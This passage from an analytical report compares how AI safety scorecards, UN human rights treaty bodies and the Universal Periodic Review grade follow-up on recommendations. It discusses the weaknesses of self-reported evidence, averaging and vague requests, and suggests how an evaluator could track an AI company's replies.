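*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the contents of the 12 frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable. Anthropic had scored 80% on the White House commitments, but that study compared it with its own promises, while this one compared it with the practices of much older industries.

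Comparisons within one scorecard are more useful, because competitors can hardly call a specific commitment impossible when one company has already made it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median.

A scorecard that records only whether a company has published a safety framework can also miss a weakened commitment. METR's *Published company policies* lists successive versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 onwards, including version 3.0 in February 2026, so Anthropic would count as having published a framework throughout. But according to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally if the risks became too great. Readers have to compare the versions to notice this change, and Stelling and colleagues warn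 that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

### Change from one edition to the next

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The method changed both times, so the rise and fall don't necessarily mean that companies became much more open and then less so.

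In 2023 the index team gathered public information and let the companies contest their scores before publication. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. The companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise in scores. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and scored a somewhat different group of companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind when looking at the fall in scores.

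Individual disclosures are better evidence of decline than total scores. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it did not in 2025.

The scores also depend on how much work a company puts into the exercise. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. They may be more open in general, or they may have been better at finding the evidence that earns points.

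The AI Safety Index relies more on expert opinion. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators from public documents, journalism and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, almost the same as its 2.67 in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

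These editions are easier to compare than those of the transparency index because the institute kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers may still have changed their standards. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ on the same six indicators, although the institute wrote that the leading companies had maintained their evaluation processes. The reviewers may have found new faults, or they may have expected more because the models had become more dangerous.

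Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, but in the same edition one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat on that framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Someone reading only the grades would have missed the broken promise that most troubled the reviewers.

### Whether scorers follow up their own advice

The AI Safety Index also includes recommendations to each company. In July 2026 the institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An outsider could later check whether OpenAI had done this by reading its policy. The institute also recommended that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection, but it is much less clear what would count as doing so.

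The July edition shows how each company's overall grade has changed, but its results don't give the status of each recommendation from the previous edition, and its method doesn't include a step for checking them. The reviewers mention some old problems, such as danger thresholds that still rarely include numbers. Readers can calculate an implementation rate for METR's requests in the gpt-oss review, but not for the index's recommendations.

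The transparency index came closest to systematic follow-up in 2024, because it reused its 2023 indicators. A company that had missed a point in 2023 knew exactly what to disclose, and the 2024 edition recorded whether it had. The team rewrote the indicators in 2025, which made follow-up harder, although it still identified some disclosures that companies had withdrawn.

Stelling and colleagues offer the most detailed starting point for follow-up. They suggested specific improvements for all 780 pairs of company and criterion. Someone could compare each suggestion with the company's next framework and record whether the company had adopted it, although this would show only what the company had written.

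### What companies do in practice

A company can publish an excellent policy and fail to follow it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. In July 2026 its scorecard recorded that Anthropic had "substantially implemented" its safety framework, citing Anthropic's own survey response, so the classification was Anthropic's own.

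Survey answers that make a company look bad are more credible, since the company has little reason to invent them. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It also disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Both facts would be hard to learn from public documents, so a survey can be useful even when nobody can verify every answer.

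Leaks, journalism and outside analysis can show where a company's practice differs from its policy. Wang and colleagues excluded these sources, partly to treat companies equally. The institute allowed press reports, and its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it, although its whistleblowing policy was reasonable. But journalists probably investigate famous companies more, and the reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no reported whistleblowing incidents.

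Two scorecards that agree may also be relying on the same evidence. The institute graded safety frameworks using indicators and underlying evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. The institute's reviewers made their own judgements, but an error in SaferAI's evidence could easily have affected the grades.

It is harder still to tell whether signing commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the commitments better.

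There is stronger evidence that the transparency index had an effect, because in 2024 companies published new facts in reports its team had requested. However, several companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data, which told the public something new but did not require them to change how they built their models.

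## How UN treaty bodies grade governments' follow-up

Since 2012 the UN Human Rights Committee has graded governments on what they did about some of its recommendations. The Committee's independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that covers matters such as torture, fair trials and free speech. Most UN human rights treaties have such a committee, called a treaty body. Treaty bodies work mainly from written accounts, much like an evaluator reading an AI company's reply.

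### From recommendation to grade

*The development of grading systems* (Ploton, 2017) reports that the Committee publishes about 25 recommendations on average after reviewing a country. It then selects between two and four of them for follow-up. Governments originally had one year to report on these, while the other recommendations generally waited about four years for the next full review. The Committee now selects three issues and asks for a report after three years, within an eight-year cycle, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations* (2026).

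Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can send their own accounts of up to 3,500 words and suggest grades, according to *Follow-up and Grading System* by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that helps activists use the UN system. NGOs are supposed to write after the government has reported, so that they can comment on its claims.

One member of the Committee, the special rapporteur for follow-up, reads the submissions and proposes a grade for each recommendation, or for each part of a complicated one. The other members discuss the proposals in public and can change them. The Committee then sends the government the results in a letter. It may ask for another report, or end the procedure and tell the government to cover the remaining points in its next full report.

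Governments therefore do not classify their own work, but they supply much of the evidence, especially when no NGO writes in.

### What the letters mean

Rodley (2009), in *Paper of the Special Rapporteur for follow-up on concluding observations*, looked for ways to assess the content of governments' replies. The first grades followed in March 2012. The UN Human Rights Committee formally adopted a scale from A to E in 2013 and later dropped its numbered subgrades. The newer wording below comes from the Committee's *Report on follow-up to the concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2024).

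| Original grade | Original meaning | Meaning in 2024 | What the original grade judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reply largely satisfactory | Evidence of significant action towards implementation | Mostly action |
| B1 | Substantive action, more information needed | B: some steps taken, more action or information needed | Action and reply |
| B2 | Initial action, more information needed | B, as above | Action and reply |
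| C1 | Reply received, but the actions do not implement the recommendation | C: action or information is irrelevant or does not implement the recommendation | Action |
| C2 | Reply received, but irrelevant | C, as above | Reply |
| D1 | No reply on some recommendations or parts | No separate grade | Cooperation |
| D2 | No reply after reminders | D: no report after reminders | Cooperation |
| E | Measures go against the recommendation | Measures or information contradict or reject the recommendation | Action |

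Even a government that gets an A may not have fully implemented the recommendation, because the 2024 wording requires only "significant action" towards implementation. An A is therefore a weaker result than GAO's label "Closed-implemented".

The scale covers both what the government did and how well it answered. Members argued about this in July 2015, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3183rd meeting* (2015). Portugal's third reply added little on several points, and the rapporteur, Sarah Cleveland, proposed a C2 for these, although some had earlier received a B2. Another member, Seibert-Fohr, objected that the lower grade might reflect badly on what Portugal had achieved. Vardzelashvili wanted to grade a government's actions, not the quality of its information, and Rodley pointed out that missing information does not show that a situation has got worse.

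The Committee settled on C1, which by its own definition meant that Portugal's actions had not implemented the recommendations, even though the complaint was that Portugal had said too little about them. Merging C1 and C2 later removed such arguments about labels, but now someone who sees only a C can't tell whether the government failed to act or failed to answer.

### Governments that openly refuse

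At the same meeting, the members discussed Hong Kong's rule that migrant domestic workers must live with their employers. When the Committee asked about repealing the rule, Hong Kong said it had no intention of doing so. Cleveland proposed a grade of C1. Yuval Shany wanted an E, arguing that refusing is different from failing to provide information. De Frouville replied that an E should be reserved for governments that move backwards, and warned that governments might otherwise become more guarded in their answers.

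Rodley suggested a new grade, C3, for a government that refuses a recommendation without doing anything that contradicts it. Cleveland agreed that the Committee could consider this later. In the meantime Hong Kong received a C2, according to *Follow-up to Concluding Observations* by the CCPR Centre, a Geneva NGO that helped bring about the grading procedure. The C2 grade was meant for irrelevant replies, but Hong Kong had answered the question directly.

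The decision soon affected the United States. Cleveland, who is American, left the room while her alternate proposed an E for holding people at Guantánamo Bay without charge and trying them before military commissions. Shany first favoured the E but then suggested reconsidering it in light of the Hong Kong grade, and the Committee changed it to C2. Rodley thought the American answer on command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, deserved an A, but the Committee gave it a C1.

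The 2024 scale has no C3 and instead now uses grade E for replies that reject a recommendation, which is close to what Shany wanted. A government that openly refuses can therefore receive a lower grade than one that never replies, which gets a D. De Frouville's warning applies here, because a government that intends to do nothing may get a better grade by being vague.

### Armenia from 2012 to 2016

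In July 2012 the UN Human Rights Committee expressed concern about continuing impunity for excessive force by Armenian police on 1 March 2008. It selected three recommendations for follow-up, covering this impunity, complaints of torture in places of imprisonment, and the independence of judges. The dates and grades below come from the Committee's *Status of follow-up to the concluding observations* (2017).

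| Subject | First reply (August 2013) | Second reply (June 2015) | Third reply (April 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police violence in 2008 and its victims | C1 | C2 | Not graded |
| Independent system for torture complaints | C1 | C2 | Not graded |
| Independence of judges | C1 | B1 | Not graded |

Armenia's first report arrived two weeks late. An Armenian NGO, the Helsinki Citizens' Assembly – Vanadzor, sent its own assessment in January 2014 and gave all three recommendations a C. The Committee gave the same grades that March. It could read the NGO's report before deciding, so the two assessments were not independent, but the report gave the Committee something to compare with the government's account.

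The Committee asked for more information by August 2014 and sent a reminder in December. When Armenia replied the following June, Cleveland found that it had not taken measures to guarantee adequate reparation for the victims of 2008 and had provided nothing new on the complaints system. Her reasons are in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3223rd meeting* (2015). The apparent decline from C1 to C2 on these two points probably reflects Armenia's second reply more than any change in its police and prisons.

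The higher grade for judicial independence, a B1, had a firmer basis. Armenia had amended its Judicial Code to make judges more independent of the government and parliament. The Committee did not rely only on Armenia's description, since it also referred to a report on the draft amendments by the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law. It still wanted to know how Armenia appointed judges and what effect the amendments had had. The B1 was for changing the law, and nobody had yet shown that judges were more independent in practice.

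Armenia's third reply arrived on the day of the deadline. Its next full report was due in less than six months, so the Committee ended the procedure and set the reply aside for the next review. Nearly four years after the recommendations, the last published grades were one B1 and two C2s. In audit-office terms, the Committee had closed all three items without finding that Armenia had fully implemented any of them.

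### How often governments get each grade

The first ten procedures in the Committee's status table were all discontinued. In nine of them, the Committee graded the government's first reply, giving 45 grades in total. A later set of 35 grades, from CCPR Centre's *The United Nations Human Rights Committee's Jurisprudence* (2025), covers the Committee's decisions on complaints by individuals. In these decisions, the Committee typically asks a government to compensate a victim, reopen a case or prevent similar violations.

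| Grade | First replies on recommendations from 2012–13 | Follow-up on individual complaints, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (9%) | 3 (9%) |
| B | 21 (47%) | 5 (14%) |
| C | 19 (42%) | 24 (69%) |
| D | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| E | 0 | 3 (9%) |
| Total | 45 | 35 |

The implementation rate in the older group is 9% if only an A counts as implementation and 56% if a B also counts. These are shares of grades, not of recommendations, because the Committee often grades parts of a recommendation separately. The Czech Republic received ten grades for four recommendations and Armenia received three for three, so the Czech Republic has over three times as much influence on the total.

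The two columns cover different tasks, so they don't show that governments became less cooperative. Even grades for complaints are hard to compare across years. The CCPR Centre reported that the share of Cs rose from 52% in 2023 to 69% in 2024 and suggested that outcomes were becoming more polarised. But the 2024 figures cover only ten cases, and Colombia received 13 of the 35 grades, 12 of them Cs. Without Colombia, the share of Cs would have been 55%.

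The CCPR Centre also converts the letters to numbers, from five for an A to one for an E, and calculates an average for each country. Colombia's average of 3.08 looks mediocre but acceptable, even though the Committee had found its response unsatisfactory on all but one point. Averaging treats the steps between letters as equal, but the letters only rank the responses, and the step from C to B need not be the same size as the step from B to A.

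### Missing reports and thin evidence

A government can avoid a bad grade by not reporting. Ploton found in 2017 that the Committee graded only the governments that had submitted a report, even if NGOs had already sent information about the others. Bosnia and Herzegovina answered the Committee once, then didn't respond to a follow-up letter and two reminders. The status table shows no second grade for it, although the scale at the time had a D2 for this situation. Peru did report, two months late, but never received a grade.

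In November 2015 the committee's chairperson objected that a government had provided no information on a complaint for years and was benefiting from its silence. To address this, Cleveland arranged meetings with governments that had ignored two notifications, and she said two such meetings had produced positive results.

Limited resources also leave replies ungraded. Cleveland had to leave Iceland out of one report because of a 10,700-word limit, and Ploton wrote that the procedure had less than one full-time member of staff. The Committee could not hold its autumn 2025 session because of the UN's financial crisis, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). In March 2026 the rapporteur, Yvonne Donders, said many follow-up reports were waiting and delays were growing.

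The Committee may have only a legal text as evidence when it grades a reply. Finland received an A in 2015 for amending its law so that detainees would get written notice of their right to a lawyer. Rodley doubted whether the reply showed that people had this right from the moment of arrest. A member of the secretariat answered that Finland had not said so explicitly, but its information indicated that the law guaranteed it, and the A stood. Portugal's A for reducing pretrial detention was based on better evidence, a fall in the number of detainees between 2012 and 2014, although that figure also came from the government being graded.

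NGOs can correct a misleading impression. Tajikistan pointed to a Supreme Court ruling on detention, and Shany thought this might justify raising the grade from C1 to B2. Civil society groups told the Committee that the ruling was only a non-binding recommendation, and the grade stayed at C1.

NGOs can also disagree with one another. One group described the appointment of Nepal's human rights commissioners as relatively transparent, while others alleged that the government had not used objective criteria set in advance. Cleveland kept the C1 because the Committee had asked Nepal to amend its appointment procedures and Nepal had not done so. She did not have to decide which NGO was right, because the Committee had recommended a specific change that she could check.

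Committees receive varying amounts of such information. UN Geneva (2016) reported that Cleveland was disappointed to receive very little from civil society in one round, and Ploton warned that people who contribute may face reprisals. In 2026, the Committee was concerned by reports that Cambodian courts had convicted and imprisoned activists for exposing alleged corruption. It had asked Cambodia to protect such people, who would be best placed to say whether the government had complied.

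The Committee nevertheless ended its follow-up on Cambodia that month, along with Botswana and Ukraine, while listing serious concerns about all three. It defends this on the grounds that the concerns pass into the next full review, for which these governments' reports are due in 2028 or 2029. Armenia's case offers some support for this, since the Committee adopted another follow-up report on the country in summer 2025, according to CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee*. But a government can leave a recommendation undone for years in the meantime, and readers can't tell from the word "discontinued" whether it has.

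### How other treaty bodies do it

In 2011 only four treaty bodies had formal follow-up procedures for specific recommendations, according to the United Nations (2011). ISHR now counts seven. Their scales differ, and the Committee against Torture has the most elaborate one. Under the method it adopted in 2015, it gives three separate marks:

- 0 to 3 for the quality of the information in the government's reply
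- A to E for how far the government has implemented the priority recommendations
- A to C for the government's plan to implement the other recommendations

This would have helped with Portugal, because the experts could have given a low mark for information without changing the mark for implementation. Ploton praised the separation but thought three sets of grades might be too complicated, and that another new system made the treaty bodies harder to compare. The third mark has a different weakness, since a government can write an excellent plan and then not follow it.

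The Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women uses four labels: implemented, partially implemented, not implemented, and not enough information to judge. The last label is valuable because it lets the experts admit that they don't know, whereas the Human Rights Committee had to choose between grades that each implied something about Portugal's conduct. But governments that prefer not to answer could take advantage of this label, unless the experts publish how often each government receives it.

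The Committee on Enforced Disappearances largely copied the Human Rights Committee's letter grades, and the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities did the same for individual complaints. When Ploton wrote, he hoped other parts of the UN would follow, including the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review one another.

### Whether the grades change anything

Ploton argued that some evidence shows grades encourage governments to act, and that in Mauritania they had contributed significantly to decisive action. He had worked on the procedure in Mauritania, Armenia and Mozambique. He was also ISHR's director of treaty body advocacy and wanted more UN bodies to adopt grading. His paper does not compare Mauritania with a similar country that received no grades, so it cannot separate the effect of the grades from the effects of local campaigners or the government's existing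 plans.

He also observed that governments were curious about the process and willing to take part, mainly to show what they had already done. This is good evidence that grading can improve reporting, but weaker evidence that it changes what governments do. The two are easy to confuse when one letter grade covers both.

A bad grade may change little on its own, as Indonesia's case shows. In 2013 the Committee recommended that Indonesia limit the death penalty to the most serious crimes. Indonesia kept executing people for drug offences, arguing that these qualified. The Committee gave it an E in 2015, and the press covered the story widely. The coverage made the violation harder to overlook, but it came after the executions.

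Most grades get far less attention. Ploton reported that the UN human rights office did nothing to publicise them and that readers could find them only deep inside the follow-up reports. If grades work by embarrassing governments or helping their critics, they can have little effect when almost nobody sees them. Defenders could therefore argue that grading has never been properly tried, but the lack of publicity also makes it less plausible that grades had large effects in the early years.

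Ploton, citing a 2015 article by Krommendijk on established democracies, wrote that scholars had neglected the domestic impact of treaty bodies' recommendations. He hoped the grades would supply data. The grades record which recommendations a government says it acted on, but to measure the effect of grading, a researcher would also need to know what happened to the 20 or so recommendations from each review that the Committee did not select for follow-up. Even then the comparison would be biased, because treaty bodies tend to select recommendations that a government can carry out within a year or two.

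### Grading an AI company's reply

METR disagreed with OpenAI over the criteria for "High" capability. If METR had graded the parts of its request separately, as the UN Human Rights Committee does, it could have recorded the explanation of ProtocolQA as done and the criteria as not done, leaving little to dispute. The evaluator should divide the request before the company replies, since otherwise either side could split it in whichever way improves its count.

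Under the Committee's 2024 scale, each of the three refusals that OpenAI publicly explained could receive an E, while a company that ignored its reviewers would get a D. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access have even more reason than the UN to avoid this ranking. "Declined, with reasons" should be a separate result that ranks no lower than failing to respond.

The first column lists replies that the company with the invented coding agent might give to the evaluator's original request, which was to make full logs, store them for 90 days, and read flagged commands within a day.

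| Company's reply | Quality of the reply | Action | What the evaluator should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Logging is on for all servers." | Complete | Reported as done, not verified | Ask for logs from days it picks itself |
| "We keep logs for an appropriate period." | Does not answer | Not enough information | Ask for the number of days |
| "We will read flagged commands weekly, because daily reading costs too much." | Complete | Daily reading declined | Record the refusal and publish the reason |

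A single grade for this reply would probably be a B, which would hide that the evaluator has not confirmed any of the three changes. If the reply and the action are marked in separate columns, a better-written letter can raise only the mark for the reply, and the company would have to supply evidence to change the mark for action.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what happens if the company doesn't reply. A "no reply" mark could appear automatically the day after the deadline, so that nobody has to choose whether to embarrass a company that provides access. If the company retires the agent or the evaluator runs out of money, the public entry should keep the last mark and its date, with a note such as "tracking ended, 90-day storage never confirmed".

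## What happened to recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question each UN member state about human rights and make recommendations to it about every four and a half years. Unlike the treaty bodies, the review has no experts who grade the follow-up, and the UN does not officially check what a government has done between reviews. Two non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have tried to count how many recommendations were acted on across many countries. One relied mostly on information from NGOs and found some action on 48% of the recommendations it had comments on, while the other relied on governments' own reports and found some action on 68%.

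### Accepting and noting

According to the Universal Rights Group, an NGO that studies the UN's human rights work, reviewers start from a report by the government under review, a compilation of UN findings and a summary of submissions from NGOs and others. Any UN member state can then ask questions and make recommendations at a session in Geneva. The government often takes three or four months to decide which recommendations to accept.

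A government under review has no formal option to reject a recommendation. If it does not support one, the UN Human Rights Council records the recommendation as "noted", together with any comments from the government. McMahon and Johnson (2016), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, explain that records from the first round of reviews distinguished refusals, general replies and silence. The Council then combined all three as "noted", so the label no longer shows whether a government refused or did not reply. Some replies fall between support and "noted". UPR Database's *About the Universal Periodic Review* mentions governments that "partially accepted" a recommendation without explaining which part they meant.

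Shah and Sivakumaran, in *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review*, count accepted recommendations among a state's voluntary commitments, and the next review is supposed to examine whether the government kept them. But acceptance has no legal force, and governments readily accept recommendations. Lane (2026), in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*, puts the acceptance rate at 73% in each of the first two rounds and 75% in the third. In a March policy paper, UPR Info (2026), a Geneva NGO that promotes the review and tracks its results, complained that governments often use the formal announcement of their replies to repeat what they have already said.

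At the next review, the government reports on its own progress. It can also publish a voluntary report halfway through, but Lane found that only 89 of the 193 member states had ever done so across three completed rounds. Governments therefore normally classify their own progress, although NGOs can send the reviewers separate accounts.

### Results after two and a half years

UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) asked governments, NGOs, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had become of the recommendations each country received, about two and a half years after its first review. The study covered 165 countries and 20,452 recommendations. UPR Info received more than 800 submissions from civil society, 37 from UN agencies, 27 from human rights institutions and 30 mid-term reports from governments. Together these contained comments on 11,527 recommendations, or 56% of the total.

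| Outcome | Recommendations | Share of those with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 2,068 | 18% |
| Partly implemented | 3,428 | 30% |
| Not implemented | 5,602 | 48% |
| Too little information to assess | 429 | 4% |

The implementation rate is 18% if only full implementation counts and 48% if partial implementation counts too. UPR Info emphasised the 48%, noting that governments still had about two years left before their next review. It had also heard that some governments rush to act shortly before a review, so the rate may have risen later. UPR Info did not consider this good practice, since it often led governments to take superficial steps without addressing the causes of a problem.

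Governments had taken some action on 55% of the recommendations they had accepted and 19% of those they had noted. Acceptance was therefore a useful but unreliable sign of what a government would do, because 41% of accepted recommendations had led to no action by that point.

Some refusals turned out to be temporary. Canada declined in 2009 to reconsider its position on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, then endorsed the declaration in November 2010. Denmark noted 51 recommendations in 2011 and announced in 2014 that it now accepted 20 of them. An evaluator could miss a change like this if it stops tracking a recommendation when an AI company declines it.

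The results also varied by subject. Governments had acted on 61 of 78 recommendations about HIV and AIDS, but had done nothing about 46 of 51 on freedom of movement. UPR Info suggested that governments are reluctant to give up control over their populations. An overall rate can therefore look respectable even if governments have avoided the recommendations that would limit their power.

### How UPR Info settled disagreements

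Often several organisations commented on the same recommendation and disagreed. UPR Info scored each claim 1 for fully implemented, 0.5 for partly and 0 for not at all, then averaged the scores. An average of 0.66 or more counted as fully implemented, 0.33 to 0.65 as partly implemented, and anything lower as not implemented.

| Government's claim | NGOs' claims | Average | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
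| Fully | One NGO: partly | 0.75 | Fully implemented |
| Fully | One NGO: not at all | 0.5 | Partly implemented |
| Fully | Two NGOs: not at all | 0.33 | Partly implemented |
| Partly | One NGO: not at all | 0.25 | Not implemented |

This rule rewards exaggeration. If an NGO reports that nothing has happened, a government can raise its rating from "not implemented" to "partly implemented" by claiming to have done everything rather than only part. One government's claim can also outweigh reports of no progress from two NGOs.

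UPR Info's method averaged claims about implementation without verifying them. Averaging works well when people make honest mistakes in both directions, but less well when one of them wants a particular result. If a government has not passed the law that reviewers asked for, the right answer is "not implemented" whatever anyone claims, and somebody has to look for the law to find out.

Under this rule, OpenAI would also have won its disagreement with METR over the criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI rated the request "implemented" and METR rated it "partially addressed". These ratings average 0.75, so UPR Info would have recorded the request as fully implemented.

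Few governments sent reports, so they had limited opportunity to inflate the results. UPR Info thought the true rate might be higher than 48%, since much of its information came from NGOs, which tend to be more critical. The mix of sources also differed from country to country. All four kinds of respondent commented on Kenya, but only NGOs commented on the United States, and nobody commented on Saudi Arabia, although it was one of the 165 countries. Comparisons between countries or regions, such as 63% with some action in Eastern Europe and 33% in Asia, therefore partly depend on who responded.

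### The recommendations without comments

UPR Info received no comments on 8,925 recommendations, 44% of the total, and their outcomes are unknown. If UPR Info's other classifications are correct, we can still calculate upper and lower limits on the true implementation rate.

| Assumption about the 8,925 | Some action | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Governments did nothing about any of them | 5,496 of 20,452 (27%) | 2,068 of 20,452 (10%) |
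| Governments acted on all of them | 14,421 of 20,452 (71%) | 10,993 of 20,452 (54%) |

In the second row, "acted on" means some action in the first results column and full implementation in the second. Both rows count as failures the 429 recommendations that UPR Info could not assess.

Neither extreme is likely, and one source of bias is small. Respondents were less willing to monitor noted recommendations, which made up 25% of all recommendations but only 21% of those with comments. Correcting for this lowers the share of recommendations with some action from 48% to about 46%.

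Other biases are harder to estimate. UPR Info explained that respondents lacked expertise, staff or knowledge of what the government had done. An NGO that has campaigned for a law for years will know whether parliament passed it, and may have helped pass it, so the recommendations with comments could have been carried out more often than the rest. But an NGO with little time might write only about the failures that anger it most, which would have the opposite effect.

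People repeating the result can easily leave out the missing 44%. UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) summarised the earlier study as finding that "one in two recommendations" had been fully or partly implemented by the halfway stage. The data support this only for recommendations with comments. McMahon and Johnson were more careful and gave the 11,527 as the total.

### Vague and specific requests

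UPR Info also sorts recommendations by the level of action they involve, on a five-step scale that the political scientist Edward McMahon devised with its support. The category usually depends on the recommendation's main verb.

| What the recommendation asks the government to do | Fully implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek help or share information | 33% | 20% | 23% |
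| Continue existing work | 30% | 34% | 31% |
| Consider a change | 26% | 21% | 48% |
| Take general action, such as "strengthen" or "promote" | 16% | 36% | 45% |
| Take specific action, such as "ratify" or "abolish" | 13% | 22% | 62% |

The rest of the recommendations were impossible to assess. Governments fully implemented 30% of requests to continue existing work but only 13% of requests for specific action, and did nothing about 62% of the specific ones. The difference is unsurprising, because a government can "continue" its efforts without doing anything new. UPR Info acknowledged that even minimal action could count as implementing a general request. It is much easier to judge whether a government has carried out a specific request, such as abolishing the death penalty.

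Specific requests may therefore have a lower rate both because they usually demand more and because it is easier to see when a government has not met them. The figures do not show how much each reason contributes.

Differences in acceptance also explain part of the gap in how often governments acted on recommendations. By Lane's figures, governments in the first round accepted 95% of requests to continue existing work but only 56% of specific ones. If governments acted on 55% of accepted recommendations and 19% of noted ones, whatever the recommendations asked for, the difference in acceptance would produce a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two categories. The actual gap was 29 points (64% against 35%), so acceptance explains at most about half of it, and probably less, because governments tend to accept easier requests.

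The scale is rough. It counts "eliminate" as a specific verb, so a request to eliminate discrimination could count as specific even though nobody could say when a government had finished. McMahon reports in *Framing the Picture* that an outside analysis found the coding more than 90% consistent, but consistent coding doesn't show that verbs are a good measure of specificity.

An AI evaluator could raise the implementation rate for its recommendations in the same way, by asking companies to "continue strengthening" their safeguards. The rate is much more informative if the evaluator publishes the wording of each request, or at least reports specific and general requests separately.

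### A higher count from governments' own reports

After UPR Info published its results, the Universal Rights Group studied 74 countries using the reports that governments wrote for their second reviews. Lane compares the two studies.

| | UPR Info | Universal Rights Group |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 165 | 74 |
| Time since the first review | About 2.5 years | About 4 years |
| Main source | NGOs | Governments |
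| Fully implemented | 18% | 48% |
| Partly implemented | 30% | 20% |
| Not implemented | 48% | 25% |
| Not assessed or not indicated | 4% | 7% |

Governments had more time in the second study, and they reported on their own work. Lane thinks the self-reporting probably matters more. The figures for Latin America and the Caribbean support this view, with the share of fully implemented recommendations at 12% in UPR Info's study and 53% in the second. Governments there would have had to finish a remarkable amount of work in under two years for timing alone to explain the increase. But the studies covered different sets of countries, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes from self-reporting.

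Lane averages the two studies to get a more objective picture, which gives 33% of recommendations fully implemented, 25% partly implemented and 36% not implemented. This resembles UPR Info's way of settling disputes and has a similar weakness. The average doesn't describe any group of countries at any one time, and it would be close to the truth only if NGOs were about as pessimistic as governments were optimistic. It is safer to report both results and say who supplied the information.

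A better test would compare what a government and its critics say about the same recommendations at the same time. Nepal's fourth review is a small example. INSEC's *Over 100 countries review Nepal's five-year human rights track record* reports that the government said it had carried out most of the recommendations from its third review. Of the 14 recommendations on equity and non-discrimination that Nepal had accepted, it had fully implemented none, partly implemented around 80% and done nothing about the rest, according to Asia News Network's *Nepal presents glowing human rights report in UN*.

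Much of this disagreement may be about what counts as "carried out". The government could claim success on most of these 14 recommendations if partial implementation counts, but on none if it doesn't. The coordinator of a national network of NGOs did tell reporters that Nepal had largely implemented the recommendations for legal reform, with two exceptions.

Lane found no study of implementation across many countries for the second or third round, so the most detailed figures still concern reviews that ended more than a decade ago. He expects lower implementation rates in those later rounds because the average number of recommendations per country rose from 111 in the first round to 210 in the third. That is plausible but untested, and many of the additional recommendations may repeat one another. UPR Info (2026) reported that participants at a 2026 policy dialogue thought the review had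 not yet reached its full potential, especially in turning new laws and policies into measurable improvements in people's lives.

### Who recommends what

Governments choose what to recommend to one another, and they have allies to protect. Lane notes that some have used the review to compliment friends and denounce enemies. Diplomacy also affects the wording, since a government that wants to avoid offence can ask another to "continue" something it already does.

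McMahon and Johnson found that acceptance varied by region in the first two rounds. African states accepted about nine in ten recommendations from other African states, and acceptance among Asian states was similar. Within the group of Western European and other states, the rate was below 70%. Only 17% of the recommendations within the African and Asian regions called for specific action, compared with 40% within the Western group, so the difference in acceptance may reflect what governments were asked to do more than how cooperative they were.

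This also affects implementation rates. A government with friendly reviewers can collect easy recommendations and truthfully report that it has carried out most of them, even if it has done less than a government with demanding reviewers and a lower rate.

Despite the bias, Cox (2019), in *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, found that states with worse human rights records received more recommendations. The paper compared the number of recommendations with an independent measure of each state's record. McMahon and Johnson also found that more democratic states tend to ask for more specific action, so the pattern isn't only a matter of region. But more recommendations aren't necessarily more demanding ones, and Cox did not examine whether they led to any improvement.

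### Whether the review caused the action

UPR Info wrote that recommendations had "triggered" action, but its study recorded only whether action had followed. In 2016 UPR Info acknowledged that the review's effect is hard to isolate because other human rights bodies often recommend the same things, but on the next page it listed a series of reforms as "direct results" of the review.

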